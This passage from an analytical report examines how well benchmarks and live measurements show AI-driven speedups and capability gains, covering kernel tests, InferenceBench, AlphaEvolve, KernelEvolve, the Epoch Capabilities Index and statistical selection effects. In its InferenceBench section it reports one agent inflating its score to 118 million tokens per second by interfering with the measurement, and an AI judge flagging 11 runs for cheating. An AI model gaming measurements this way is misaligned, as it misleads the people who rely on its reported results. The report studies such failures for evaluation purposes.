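In isolation, Claude Code's kernels were faster than KDA's at every level, and at least as many of them were correct. Once deployed, they scored about a third as much. Their deployed speeds were close, at 1.09 for Claude Code and 1.13 for KDA, so nearly all of the gap in score came from reliability. KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in six. In four of the other five, the researchers couldn't find a working subset of Claude Code's kernels within the allowed number of attempts, and in the fifth the results were too inaccurate.

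KDA uses the same Claude model as Claude Code, but it first makes a plan and then has GPT-5.6 review each kernel. This process may well have caught mistakes that the kernel tests missed. KDA also used about 50% more agent-hours on this set, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the planning and review rather than the extra hours.

The way the score works makes the gap look larger. It is the product of three averages:

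score = speedup × correctness × share of models that worked

KDA's score is 1.13 × 0.98 × 1.00, or 1.11, and Claude Code's is 1.09 × 0.61 × 0.52, or 0.35. A model that never runs lowers both of the last two terms, so the formula counts that failure twice. Without the correctness term, KDA's score would be about twice Claude Code's instead of three times. The formula also explains how Dr. Kernel came second with kernels slower than the production ones. It had few winning kernels to install, so less could go wrong.

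Leaving all the production kernels in place would score about 1, and only KDA's two sets of kernels scored higher. A company that tested each model before release could do better than the score suggests, because it could install the new kernels where they worked and keep the old ones elsewhere. It would still have to run those tests, and it could not predict from a score on isolated kernels how much improvement to expect.

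### A closer look at FlashInfer-Bench's substitution test

Xing and colleagues tried to measure directly how a kernel's speed affects a server. They took one operation, an addition followed by RMSNorm, and swapped three versions of its kernel into SGLang while it served Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline version came from the FlashInfer library, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote the others. These are the results at a batch size of 64, with request times averaged over four requests:

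| Version | Kernel time (ms) | Request time (ms) | Extra kernel time (ms) | Extra request time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 0.0112 | 934 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 | 939 | 0.0048 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0247 | 1,055 | 0.0135 | 121 |

The measurements don't fit Xing and colleagues' conclusion that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system. If it did, the extra time per request would equal the extra time per call multiplied by the number of calls. The number of calls should be the same for all three versions, since the model and the length of the requests did not change. But the Gemini result implies about 1,040 calls per request (5 ms / 0.0048 ms), and the GPT-5 result implies about 9,000 (121 ms / 0.0135 ms). With 9,000 calls, Gemini's kernel should have added 43 ms instead of 5 ms.

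Amdahl's law shows the same inconsistency. The Gemini result implies that the operation takes about 1.2% of the baseline request time, while the GPT-5 result implies 10.7%. Noise could explain this, since four requests are a small sample and the 5-millisecond difference is only 0.5% of the request time. Xing and colleagues treat overhead of up to 0.8% from their substitution tool as minimal. GPT-5's kernel may also have been much slower on other input sizes, such as those that occur while the model processes a prompt.

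The order of the results fits their conclusion, since slower kernels went with slower requests. However, neither AI-written kernel was an improvement. Gemini's kernel is described in the set-up as faster than the baseline, but at batch size 64 it took 43% longer. At that batch size, the experiment is evidence that a slower kernel can slow down a server. The SGLang and LMDeploy results from *Kernel-Smith* are better evidence that a faster kernel can speed one up, and those gains were at most 3%.

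### InferenceBench: tuning the whole server

Besides changing kernels, an AI agent can choose the serving engine, store the model's numbers in a shorter format or change how the server groups requests. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests whether agents can make good use of these options. Each agent gets a 7-billion-parameter language model, one H100 chip, internet access and two hours to set up the fastest server it can.

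The four scenarios measure the time until the first token of an answer to a long prompt, the time per token in a long answer, the number of requests per second under heavy load, and a mixture of all three. In each, the score is the speedup over a plain PyTorch server. The final score comes from a held-out test. The server must keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and an AI judge looks for cheating. A run that fails any of these checks counts as a speedup of 1.

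The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and coding agent, with three runs per scenario, for 180 runs in total. They also ran SMAC for two hours. SMAC is an ordinary search program that tries different vLLM settings and uses the results to choose the next ones.

| Set-up | First token | Time per token | Heavy load | Mixture | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search over vLLM settings | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 | 11.53 |
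| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 | 8.08 |
| vLLM with default settings | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 | 4.05 |

Much of the best agent's combined speedup of 8.08x comes from the weak baseline. Installing vLLM with its default settings gives 4.05x, and the agent doubled that. It produced tokens more than five times as fast as default vLLM in long answers, but was about 30% slower under heavy load. The other agents' averages were all below default vLLM's under heavy load too.

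A large gap between plain PyTorch and a real serving engine is normal. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), vLLM had 20.5 times the throughput of a simpler server that already processed requests in batches of 32. The two systems differed in scheduling, memory management and kernels, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require changing one component at a time within the same engine, and the same is true for an agent's finished server in InferenceBench.

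SMAC, a simple search program, beat every agent, even though the agents knew the relevant techniques and mentioned most of them in their notes. People had helped SMAC by selecting the settings for it to explore and automating the measurements. But the agents hardly searched. They used vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs, and the median run tried just one combination of non-default settings in two hours. When the researchers gave three of the models up to eight hours, two did slightly worse than with two hours and the third barely improved.

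Many agents also failed to keep the improvements they had found. Only 117 of the 180 runs ended with a server that passed every check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89, but it would have scored 7.77 if each run had submitted the best valid server it had measured. In one run, a version of GPT-5.3 reported 118 million tokens per second by interfering with the measurement. Its server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers when it needed 121.6. The judge flagged 11 runs in total, including this one.

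Better instructions fixed much of the reliability problem. In a second prompt, the researchers told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and reserve the last 15 minutes for checking the server. They didn't suggest any particular engine or settings. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the checks in 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its combined speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher than any agent had reached with the original prompt.

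## Gains measured in live services and training runs

The servers in InferenceBench handled requests that researchers had prepared. A company that puts a change into its live service can measure the effect on real requests, across thousands of machines and over months. Real traffic includes inputs that no test covers, and a large fleet includes older chips and machines that several jobs share. Measuring over months also reveals problems that build up slowly, such as a kernel that leaks a little memory on each call and crashes the server after a week.

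### What a live measurement needs

While a company tests one change to a live service, requests get longer or shorter and engineers keep updating the software. The vLLM updates mentioned earlier raised throughput by 7% in 127 days, so a company that compared its servers before and after a four-month rollout could credit a new kernel with gains that came from ordinary updates.

A company can measure the gain from a change by using a control group. It installs the change on randomly chosen machines, keeps the old version on the rest, and compares the two groups over the same days. This doesn't work for a rule that decides where jobs run, because each decision affects the space left for other jobs. In that case the company can compare whole data centers, or alternate between the old rule and the new one.

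Small gains also take a long time to detect without a control group. Suppose the share of capacity in use varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a new rule adds 0.7 points. If the days are independent, the difference between the average for the week before and the week after has a standard error of 2 × √(2/7), or about 1.1 points, which is larger than the gain. With 200 days on each side, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, but a lot else will have changed by then. A control group goes through most of the same fluctuations, so comparing the two groups largely cancels them out.

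A claim of relative improvement should also include how common the problem was. Anthropic's thousandfold cut in one class of API errors might have helped one customer in ten or one in a million. The company also has to check what got worse. For example, a server that groups more requests together can process more of them per second but make each user wait longer.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Two of the best-known live results come from AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a search that starts with an engineer, who supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

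1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the chosen program.
4. The evaluation function runs and scores the edited version.
5. The new version goes into the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. Its database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach too early. Short tests reject bad proposals before longer tests begin. A search needs thousands of proposals, compared with millions for an earlier system called FunSearch, so AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single proposal.

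When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the original program instead of improved ones, the results got worse. They ran that comparison on two mathematical problems, so it doesn't show how much the evolutionary search contributed to the gains at Google's data centers.

### The scheduling rule

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processor cores, it can't accept more jobs and the cores sit idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that could take a job, and found this rule:

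score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly.

For example, a job might need 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 GB free, *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher, and that machine will still have room for another job of the same kind. The second machine would have been left with 48 GB of memory and only one core.

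AlphaEvolve's proposals first ran in a simulator that used past workloads from Google's fleet. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the existing rule, and Google introduced it across the fleet. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. The accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had been in use for more than a year.

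This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because a held-out test and a live measurement agree. A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have put a job on a machine unable to run it, because Borg excludes those machines first. By contrast, Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* uses simulations to forecast that LARS, a method for rescheduling virtual machines, would cut migrations by 4.5%.

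Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they made the comparison after the rollout. The new rule was on every machine, so there was no control group, and they presumably compared the fleet with its own past or with a simulation of the old rule. They also give no figures for side effects such as how long jobs waited. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) gave the same 0.7% when Google advertised the system to customers in December 2025. Repeating the figure doesn't show that the gain holds for the jobs Google runs now.

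### The Gemini kernel

The 23% speedup came from changing how a kernel divides large matrices into blocks, called tiles, to multiply them. Tiles that are too large don't fit into the chip's fast memory, but if they are too small, the chip wastes time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, timing each proposal on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google put the new rule into production. The 23% is an average "across all kernels", so it may include shapes used in the search.

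The two figures imply that the kernel took about 4% to 5% of the original training time. If "23% faster" refers to speed, the kernel's running time fell by 18.7%, so for the whole run to get 1% shorter, the kernel must have taken 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of the total. If the phrase means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only that share.

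Rounding affects the estimate of the kernel's share of training time more than the wording does. Any reduction from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%, so the share could be anywhere between about 2% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that the chips did nothing else useful while the kernel ran, and that the 23% average reflects how often training uses each shape. Novikov and colleagues call the 1% a "corresponding" reduction but do not say whether they timed the training or calculated the saving from the kernel's share.

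The saving in labor is less certain. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the kernel from several months to days, while Google DeepMind announced a reduction from weeks to days. Either would be a large saving, but the difference suggests that the starting figure is an estimate of how long engineers would have taken.

### What 1% is worth in days

On a training run of 100 days, a 1% saving brings the finish forward by one day. To compare the saving with the general pace of AI progress, it has to go into other units. Each year, developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, a one-time saving of a fraction *x* is worth

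days of progress = 365 × ln[1/(1 − x)] / ln(g)

With *x* = 0.01 and *g* = 3, ordinary progress would have delivered the same saving in about 3.3 days.

The answer depends on *g*, which nobody knows very well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of openly available models to estimate a threefold gain per year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate is for running models, and the rate for training them may differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets this estimate beside two others: Epoch AI's finding that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halves about every eight months, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year.

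More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing requirement falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing its statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability. It reaches 60-fold by weighting the different capability levels subjectively.

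| Yearly gain in efficiency | Days of progress from a 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 |
| 4-fold | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | 0.9 |

The faster the field moves, the fewer days of progress a fixed saving represents. If efficiency triples each year, about 110 separate savings of 1% would equal one year of progress. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains from this kind of self-optimization as moderate.

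This formula doesn't apply to the 0.7% of computing capacity recovered by the scheduling rule. Google's fleet also runs search, email and video, and the rule balances processor cores and ordinary memory. Converting the figure into days of AI progress would require knowing how much of the recovered capacity went into developing models.

### AlphaEvolve's later results

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed several more uses. Google now regularly uses the system in designing its TPUs. The system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut write amplification, the amount of data written to storage per unit of data users save, by 20%. It also suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less storage space.

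These savings are useful, but they are in different units and can't be added together. Their side effects also matter. Spanner, for example, writes new data quickly and reorganizes it later. Reorganizing less often reduces writing, but it can slow down reading and take up more space. Google DeepMind reports only the reduction in writing, so readers can't tell whether the database improved overall.

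Some customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. The search took three weeks and went through nearly 6,000 programs, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut running time by over 90%, but this was in early testing on benchmark datasets. Customers write their own evaluation functions, so the strength of each result depends on a test that outsiders haven't seen. Here too, qualifiers get lost. The advertising group WPP gained 5–10% in accuracy across different uses, but Google DeepMind's list gives the gain as 10%.

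Neither of these 2026 updates includes a newer figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from May 2025 is still Google's most recent.

### KernelEvolve

Meta often runs more than 1,500 models to choose advertisements, using chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own MTIA chips. A kernel written for one chip may run badly or not at all on another. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by Meta's engineers, describes an AI agent that writes kernels for all these chips. The agent searches a tree of possible versions, measures each one, and looks up the chip's documentation. The documentation is essential for MTIA because no public language model has been trained on code for it.

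In the paper, the new kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch. The 17-fold result is for the backward pass of RMSNorm, a rescaling step, on an MTIA chip. For a convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence of user actions, Meta's engineers compared the new kernels with two PyTorch versions. One calls the operation directly. The other first reshapes the data into two dimensions, a common trick for using better-tuned library code.

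| Chip | Speedup over the direct version | Speedup over the reshaped version |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Meta MTIA v3 | 6.54 | 4.71 |

On the MI350, the better baseline removes nearly all of the gain. The speedup is largest on Meta's own chip, where the libraries are less mature. All these results are for the data shape Meta uses in production. On a much larger shape, the H100 kernel ran at about half the speed of the reshaped version. Meta therefore keeps the old code and uses it wherever the new kernel is slower.

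Some of KernelEvolve's most valuable kernels have no meaningful speedup figure, because there is no earlier running time to compare with. One step in preparing data for Meta's models replaces each ID in a list with its position in a table. Five of the PyTorch operations this step uses didn't exist on the MTIA v2i chip. A single missing operation can keep a whole model off a chip, or force Meta to prepare the data on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to requests that have to finish within 100 milliseconds. The sensible comparison is therefore the cost and response time of running the whole model on the new chip against running it wherever it would otherwise have gone.

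Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (April 2026) reported gains for whole models. Throughput rose by more than 60% for an advertising model called Andromeda on Nvidia chips, and training throughput rose by more than 25% for another model on Meta's MTIA chips. A 60% rise means that the same traffic needs 37.5% less chip time, so the operations that KernelEvolve improved must have taken at least that share of chip time before. This is far more than the 6% limit that FastKernels found for serving large language models. A likely reason is that Meta's models use many custom operations that the chip makers' libraries don't cover.

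The 60% gain was measured against a strong baseline that used compiled code and the chip makers' own libraries. But Meta doesn't mention a control group, a test period or the effect on response times. The figure also covers only one model, so Meta's total computing bill for advertising won't have fallen by anywhere near 37.5%.

In *Agentic kernels in production*, Baseten, a company that sells model serving, reports similar variation from one method. It says its optimization agents cut response time by 42.3% on the image generator Qwen-Image and by 15.2% on another, FLUX.2, and raised tokens per second by 5.5% on the language model MiniMax M3. Expressed as speedups, these gains are about 1.73x, 1.18x and 1.06x. These are the vendor's own figures, but the small gain for the language model is in line with the FastKernels results.

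### Speed, capability and research

Most of these changes can't make a model more capable, because the tests require its output to stay the same. KernelEvolve rejects a kernel whose results don't match the reference, and AlphaEvolve's tiling rule changes how the chip divides up a multiplication without changing the multiplication itself. A Gemini model trained with the faster kernel should be essentially the same, but finish training slightly sooner. At Meta, a separate part of the system looks for better advertising models, and KernelEvolve makes them run efficiently. At Klarna, however, AlphaEvolve rewrote the model's design, which could change its quality. The doubled training speed is not evidence for the improvement in quality, which needs its own test.

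Saving chip time or engineering time does not necessarily speed up AI research. A company can use the chip time it saves for more experiments, but it can also serve more customers or buy fewer chips. An engineer who gets a kernel in days instead of months can do other work, but the next model will arrive sooner only if that kernel, or the engineer's time, was delaying it.

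## Broad benchmarks: what a higher general score shows

A claim that AI helped build a better model needs a test of the model's capabilities, because making a model run faster doesn't make it more capable. A single benchmark covers only one kind of task. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. To compare models over longer periods, analysts combine many benchmarks into an index.

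### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method relies on some models having taken more than one of the same tests. If several models took both test A and test B and did much worse on B, then B is harder, and a new model that took only B can go on the same scale as one that took only A. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, compared with 37 in Todd's account.

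*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is its slope, which controls how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates these numbers together from the table of benchmark results, then rescales the capability scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

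One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a score of 165 "10% better" than 150. What a point is worth on an actual test depends on the test. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. The formula gives these expected scores:

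| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |

Near the middle of the range, one ECI point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. The last two rows are the scores that Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief* for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. At that level, a three-point lead corresponds to 3 percentage points on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test is most sensitive to models near its own difficulty, which is why ARC-AGI barely separates these two.

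An index can still distinguish the strongest models after some of its tests saturate, but only if other tests remain hard. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a leading model's position can depend on a few tests. Epoch also publishes a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the model's position with 90% probability if the formula is right. A lead of two or three points may be smaller than that uncertainty.

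### Which tests, and how they are run

A single overall score can hide differences in what models do well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 on math benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A company choosing a model to write its training code might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

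Mantell and Stewart's October figures for the same two models were two to three points higher, at 169 and 166, probably because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. Comparisons of ECI scores are safest within one version of the index.

In another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, changes to the tests erased a five-point lead in about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports the scores from three versions. In the first, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of graduate-level science questions, and the lead shrank to 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, and both models scored 53.

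Benchmark scores also depend on the rules for running the test. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI, which passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pair scored 93% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Its average across the company's overall index hardly changed (75.1% against 74.9%). The 93% is a fair measure of what a customer gets when Opus 4.8 takes the refused questions, and the 56% of what Fable 5 will answer by itself, but neither isolates how much science Fable 5 knows.

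Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting but ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. If an old model were tested at medium effort and a new one at maximum, the difference in their scores would include gains from extra computing.

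Developers can also tune a model towards the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Averaging 41 tests dilutes the effect of tuning towards one of them, but not the effect of tuning towards the kind of short, easily graded task that most of them use. Secret questions help, and Artificial Analysis raised the share of secret questions in its index from 20% to 45% over the same updates.

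Another possible check is a new test of the same skill, but it has to be equally difficult. Epoch's researchers worried that models knew the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is almost a decade old, from their training data, so they also used the 2026 sequel. At each game's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates can't show how much prior knowledge helped, but they make it unlikely that Astra's skill came only from memory.

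### The model or the software around it

A model's score usually reflects both its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the software around them. This software controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how often it can try again. An AI agent can rewrite the software in hours, without retraining the model, and this may raise the score as much as a new model would.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra direct robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Without changing Astra's weights, Robocurve then added control tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.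 Ten attempts is a small sample, but a difference in successes that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The software that runs a model can also reverse a ranking. In ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks such as handling email and bills, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the agent program Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38% in Claude Code. The choice of model generally had a larger effect on results, but the software mattered more for stronger models.

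To separate the two kinds of gain, a tester has to run both models in both versions of the software. Here are invented success rates:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 50% | 65% |

The new model and software together score 25 points higher than the old model and software. Switching to the new model adds 10 points with the old software and 17 with the new software, so even with all four results there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the model and the software.

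Published results often lack two of the four cells. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8%, but the newer models ran with stronger agent software than the earlier ones. The increase is good evidence that the whole system, model and software together, has improved. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round. If it used the same software as Fable 5, Fable 5's lead over it comes from the model.

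### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Companies and AI agents often try many versions of a model or its software and keep whichever scores highest. That version's score usually reflects luck as well as quality. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's null-loop result, described earlier, an agent that tries 99 useless changes accepts about 4.2 of them, and its score rises on average by 2.51 standard deviations of the test's noise.

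If repeated scores of the same system on a test have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected false gain is 2.51 × 2, or about 5.0 points. If the system's true score is 50, the score in the agent's log would climb from about 50 to about 55 in about four steps, much as it would if the agent were making progress.

If the agent scored 1,000 useless changes, it would accept about 6.5 of them, and the false gain would grow to about 6.5 points. The false gain depends on how many candidates the agent scores, regardless of how many rounds they are spread over.

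The result rests on several assumptions:

- No change makes the system better or worse.
- The errors in the scores are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties.
- The errors follow a normal distribution. The figure of 2.51 needs this, but the figure of 4.2 does not.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because candidates are normally tested on the same questions. Luck that all the versions share can't make one look better than another. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected false gain halves to about 2.5 points, although the agent still accepts 4.2 changes on average. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the agent accepts no changes.

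An unbiased held-out test removes the false gain on average, but the protection weakens if the developer uses that test to choose between versions, because choosing the highest score again favors versions that scored well by chance. In practice the effect may be modest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle's data-science competitions that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. To measure the effect in a particular system, a developer can run the same search with shuffled scores as feedback and see how much improvement it still reports.

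### Graders that share errors

Fresh questions don't help if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. Suppose an AI grader prefers long answers, and an agent's changes make answers longer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the held-out test then gives, on average,

measured gain = true gain + λ × (increase in the development grader's bias)

where λ is the degree to which the held-out grader shares that bias. If the changes bring a true gain of 1 point and longer answers win another 6 from the development grader, the development score rises by 7. A held-out test with the same grader (λ = 1) also gives a gain of 7. A grader that shares half the bias gives 4, and one that doesn't share it at all gives the correct answer, 1. Adding more questions makes each of these figures more precise without bringing the wrong ones any closer to the truth.

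Switching to a grader from another company doesn't guarantee a low λ, because AI models from different companies can have the same preferences. In the experiment described earlier, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. Estimating λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a set of examples with known answers.

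Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found this problem in AI reviewers of scientific papers, which accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves the reviewers along with the writers. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it is reliably more accurate on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, and the system then deletes every score the old reviewer gave. The system also rewards new reviewers for catching AI-written papers that the old one accepted.

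Averaged over four AI reviewers, the new system's best writer gets 1.86 times as many papers accepted as a writer improved against a fixed reviewer. The reviewers disagree widely, accepting 5%, 40%, 86% and 31% of the best writer's papers. All four preferred the new writer, which is some evidence that it is better. But the reviewers could share a bias that the new writer has learned to satisfy, and human experts would have to read the papers to rule that out.

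### REUSE: accepting changes on a reused benchmark

Good test questions are expensive, so developers reuse them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule, REUSE, that makes this safe under certain conditions. The rule deals with three ways of accepting a useless change: picking the luckiest of several candidates, running so many comparisons that one succeeds by chance, and adapting later candidates to the results of earlier ones.

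In each round, the system that proposes changes submits K candidates, and REUSE reveals only which one it accepted, if any. The system receives no test scores or list of failed tasks, but it can use separate development data without restriction.

For each candidate, REUSE looks at the tasks on which the candidate and the current system had different outcomes. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these on average. A candidate that wins 60 out of 100 would do at least that well by luck only 2.8% of the time, which passes an ordinary 5% test. REUSE demands much more. In round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, each comparison gets an error allowance of

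δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K]

Here α is the total error the developer will tolerate, and H is the number of decision sequences that could have led to this point. Dividing by H accounts for anything the proposing system could have learned from past decisions. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the allowance in the first round is about 0.0016, so the candidate with 60 wins fails.

In return, REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change it accepts over the whole run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test samples. The guarantee assumes that the test tasks are a random sample that played no part in development, and that the proposing system learns nothing about them except REUSE's decisions. A public benchmark that was in a model's training data would violate the first assumption.

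As a tradeoff, REUSE misses small improvements, especially late in a run. If the old and new systems differ on 10% of tasks, a test of 2,000 tasks can reliably detect a gain of about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, a gain must be about 6 points to be detected reliably. With 10,000 tasks, these thresholds are 1.2 and 2.7 points.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a small problem, predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. The team repeated this 30 times for each method and test size, and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The worst method, a search inspired by AlphaEvolve that keeps the highest scorers, made about 429 acceptances, of which 89 (20.7%) were false. REUSE made about 270 acceptances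 across both test sizes, and none were false.

The false acceptances did surprisingly little harm. With 2,000 test examples, keeping the best candidate in each round led to 75 false acceptances, yet the final programs improved by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 with REUSE. The reused test overstated the simple method's gain by only 0.43 points. In this experiment, REUSE produced a better record of which changes had worked, but not a larger gain. That record matters for counting improvements or arguing that they are accumulating.

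A simpler rule that splits the error allowance evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no false acceptances. But with 2,000 examples, its programs improved by only 2.35 points, probably because REUSE is more lenient in the early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. Coding agents and language-model training would be a harder trial for REUSE because their tests are noisier and their graders less reliable. Its guarantee also doesn't cover a biased grader.

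### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Even a real gain on a broad index may be weak evidence about research ability, because most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task, with no human help.

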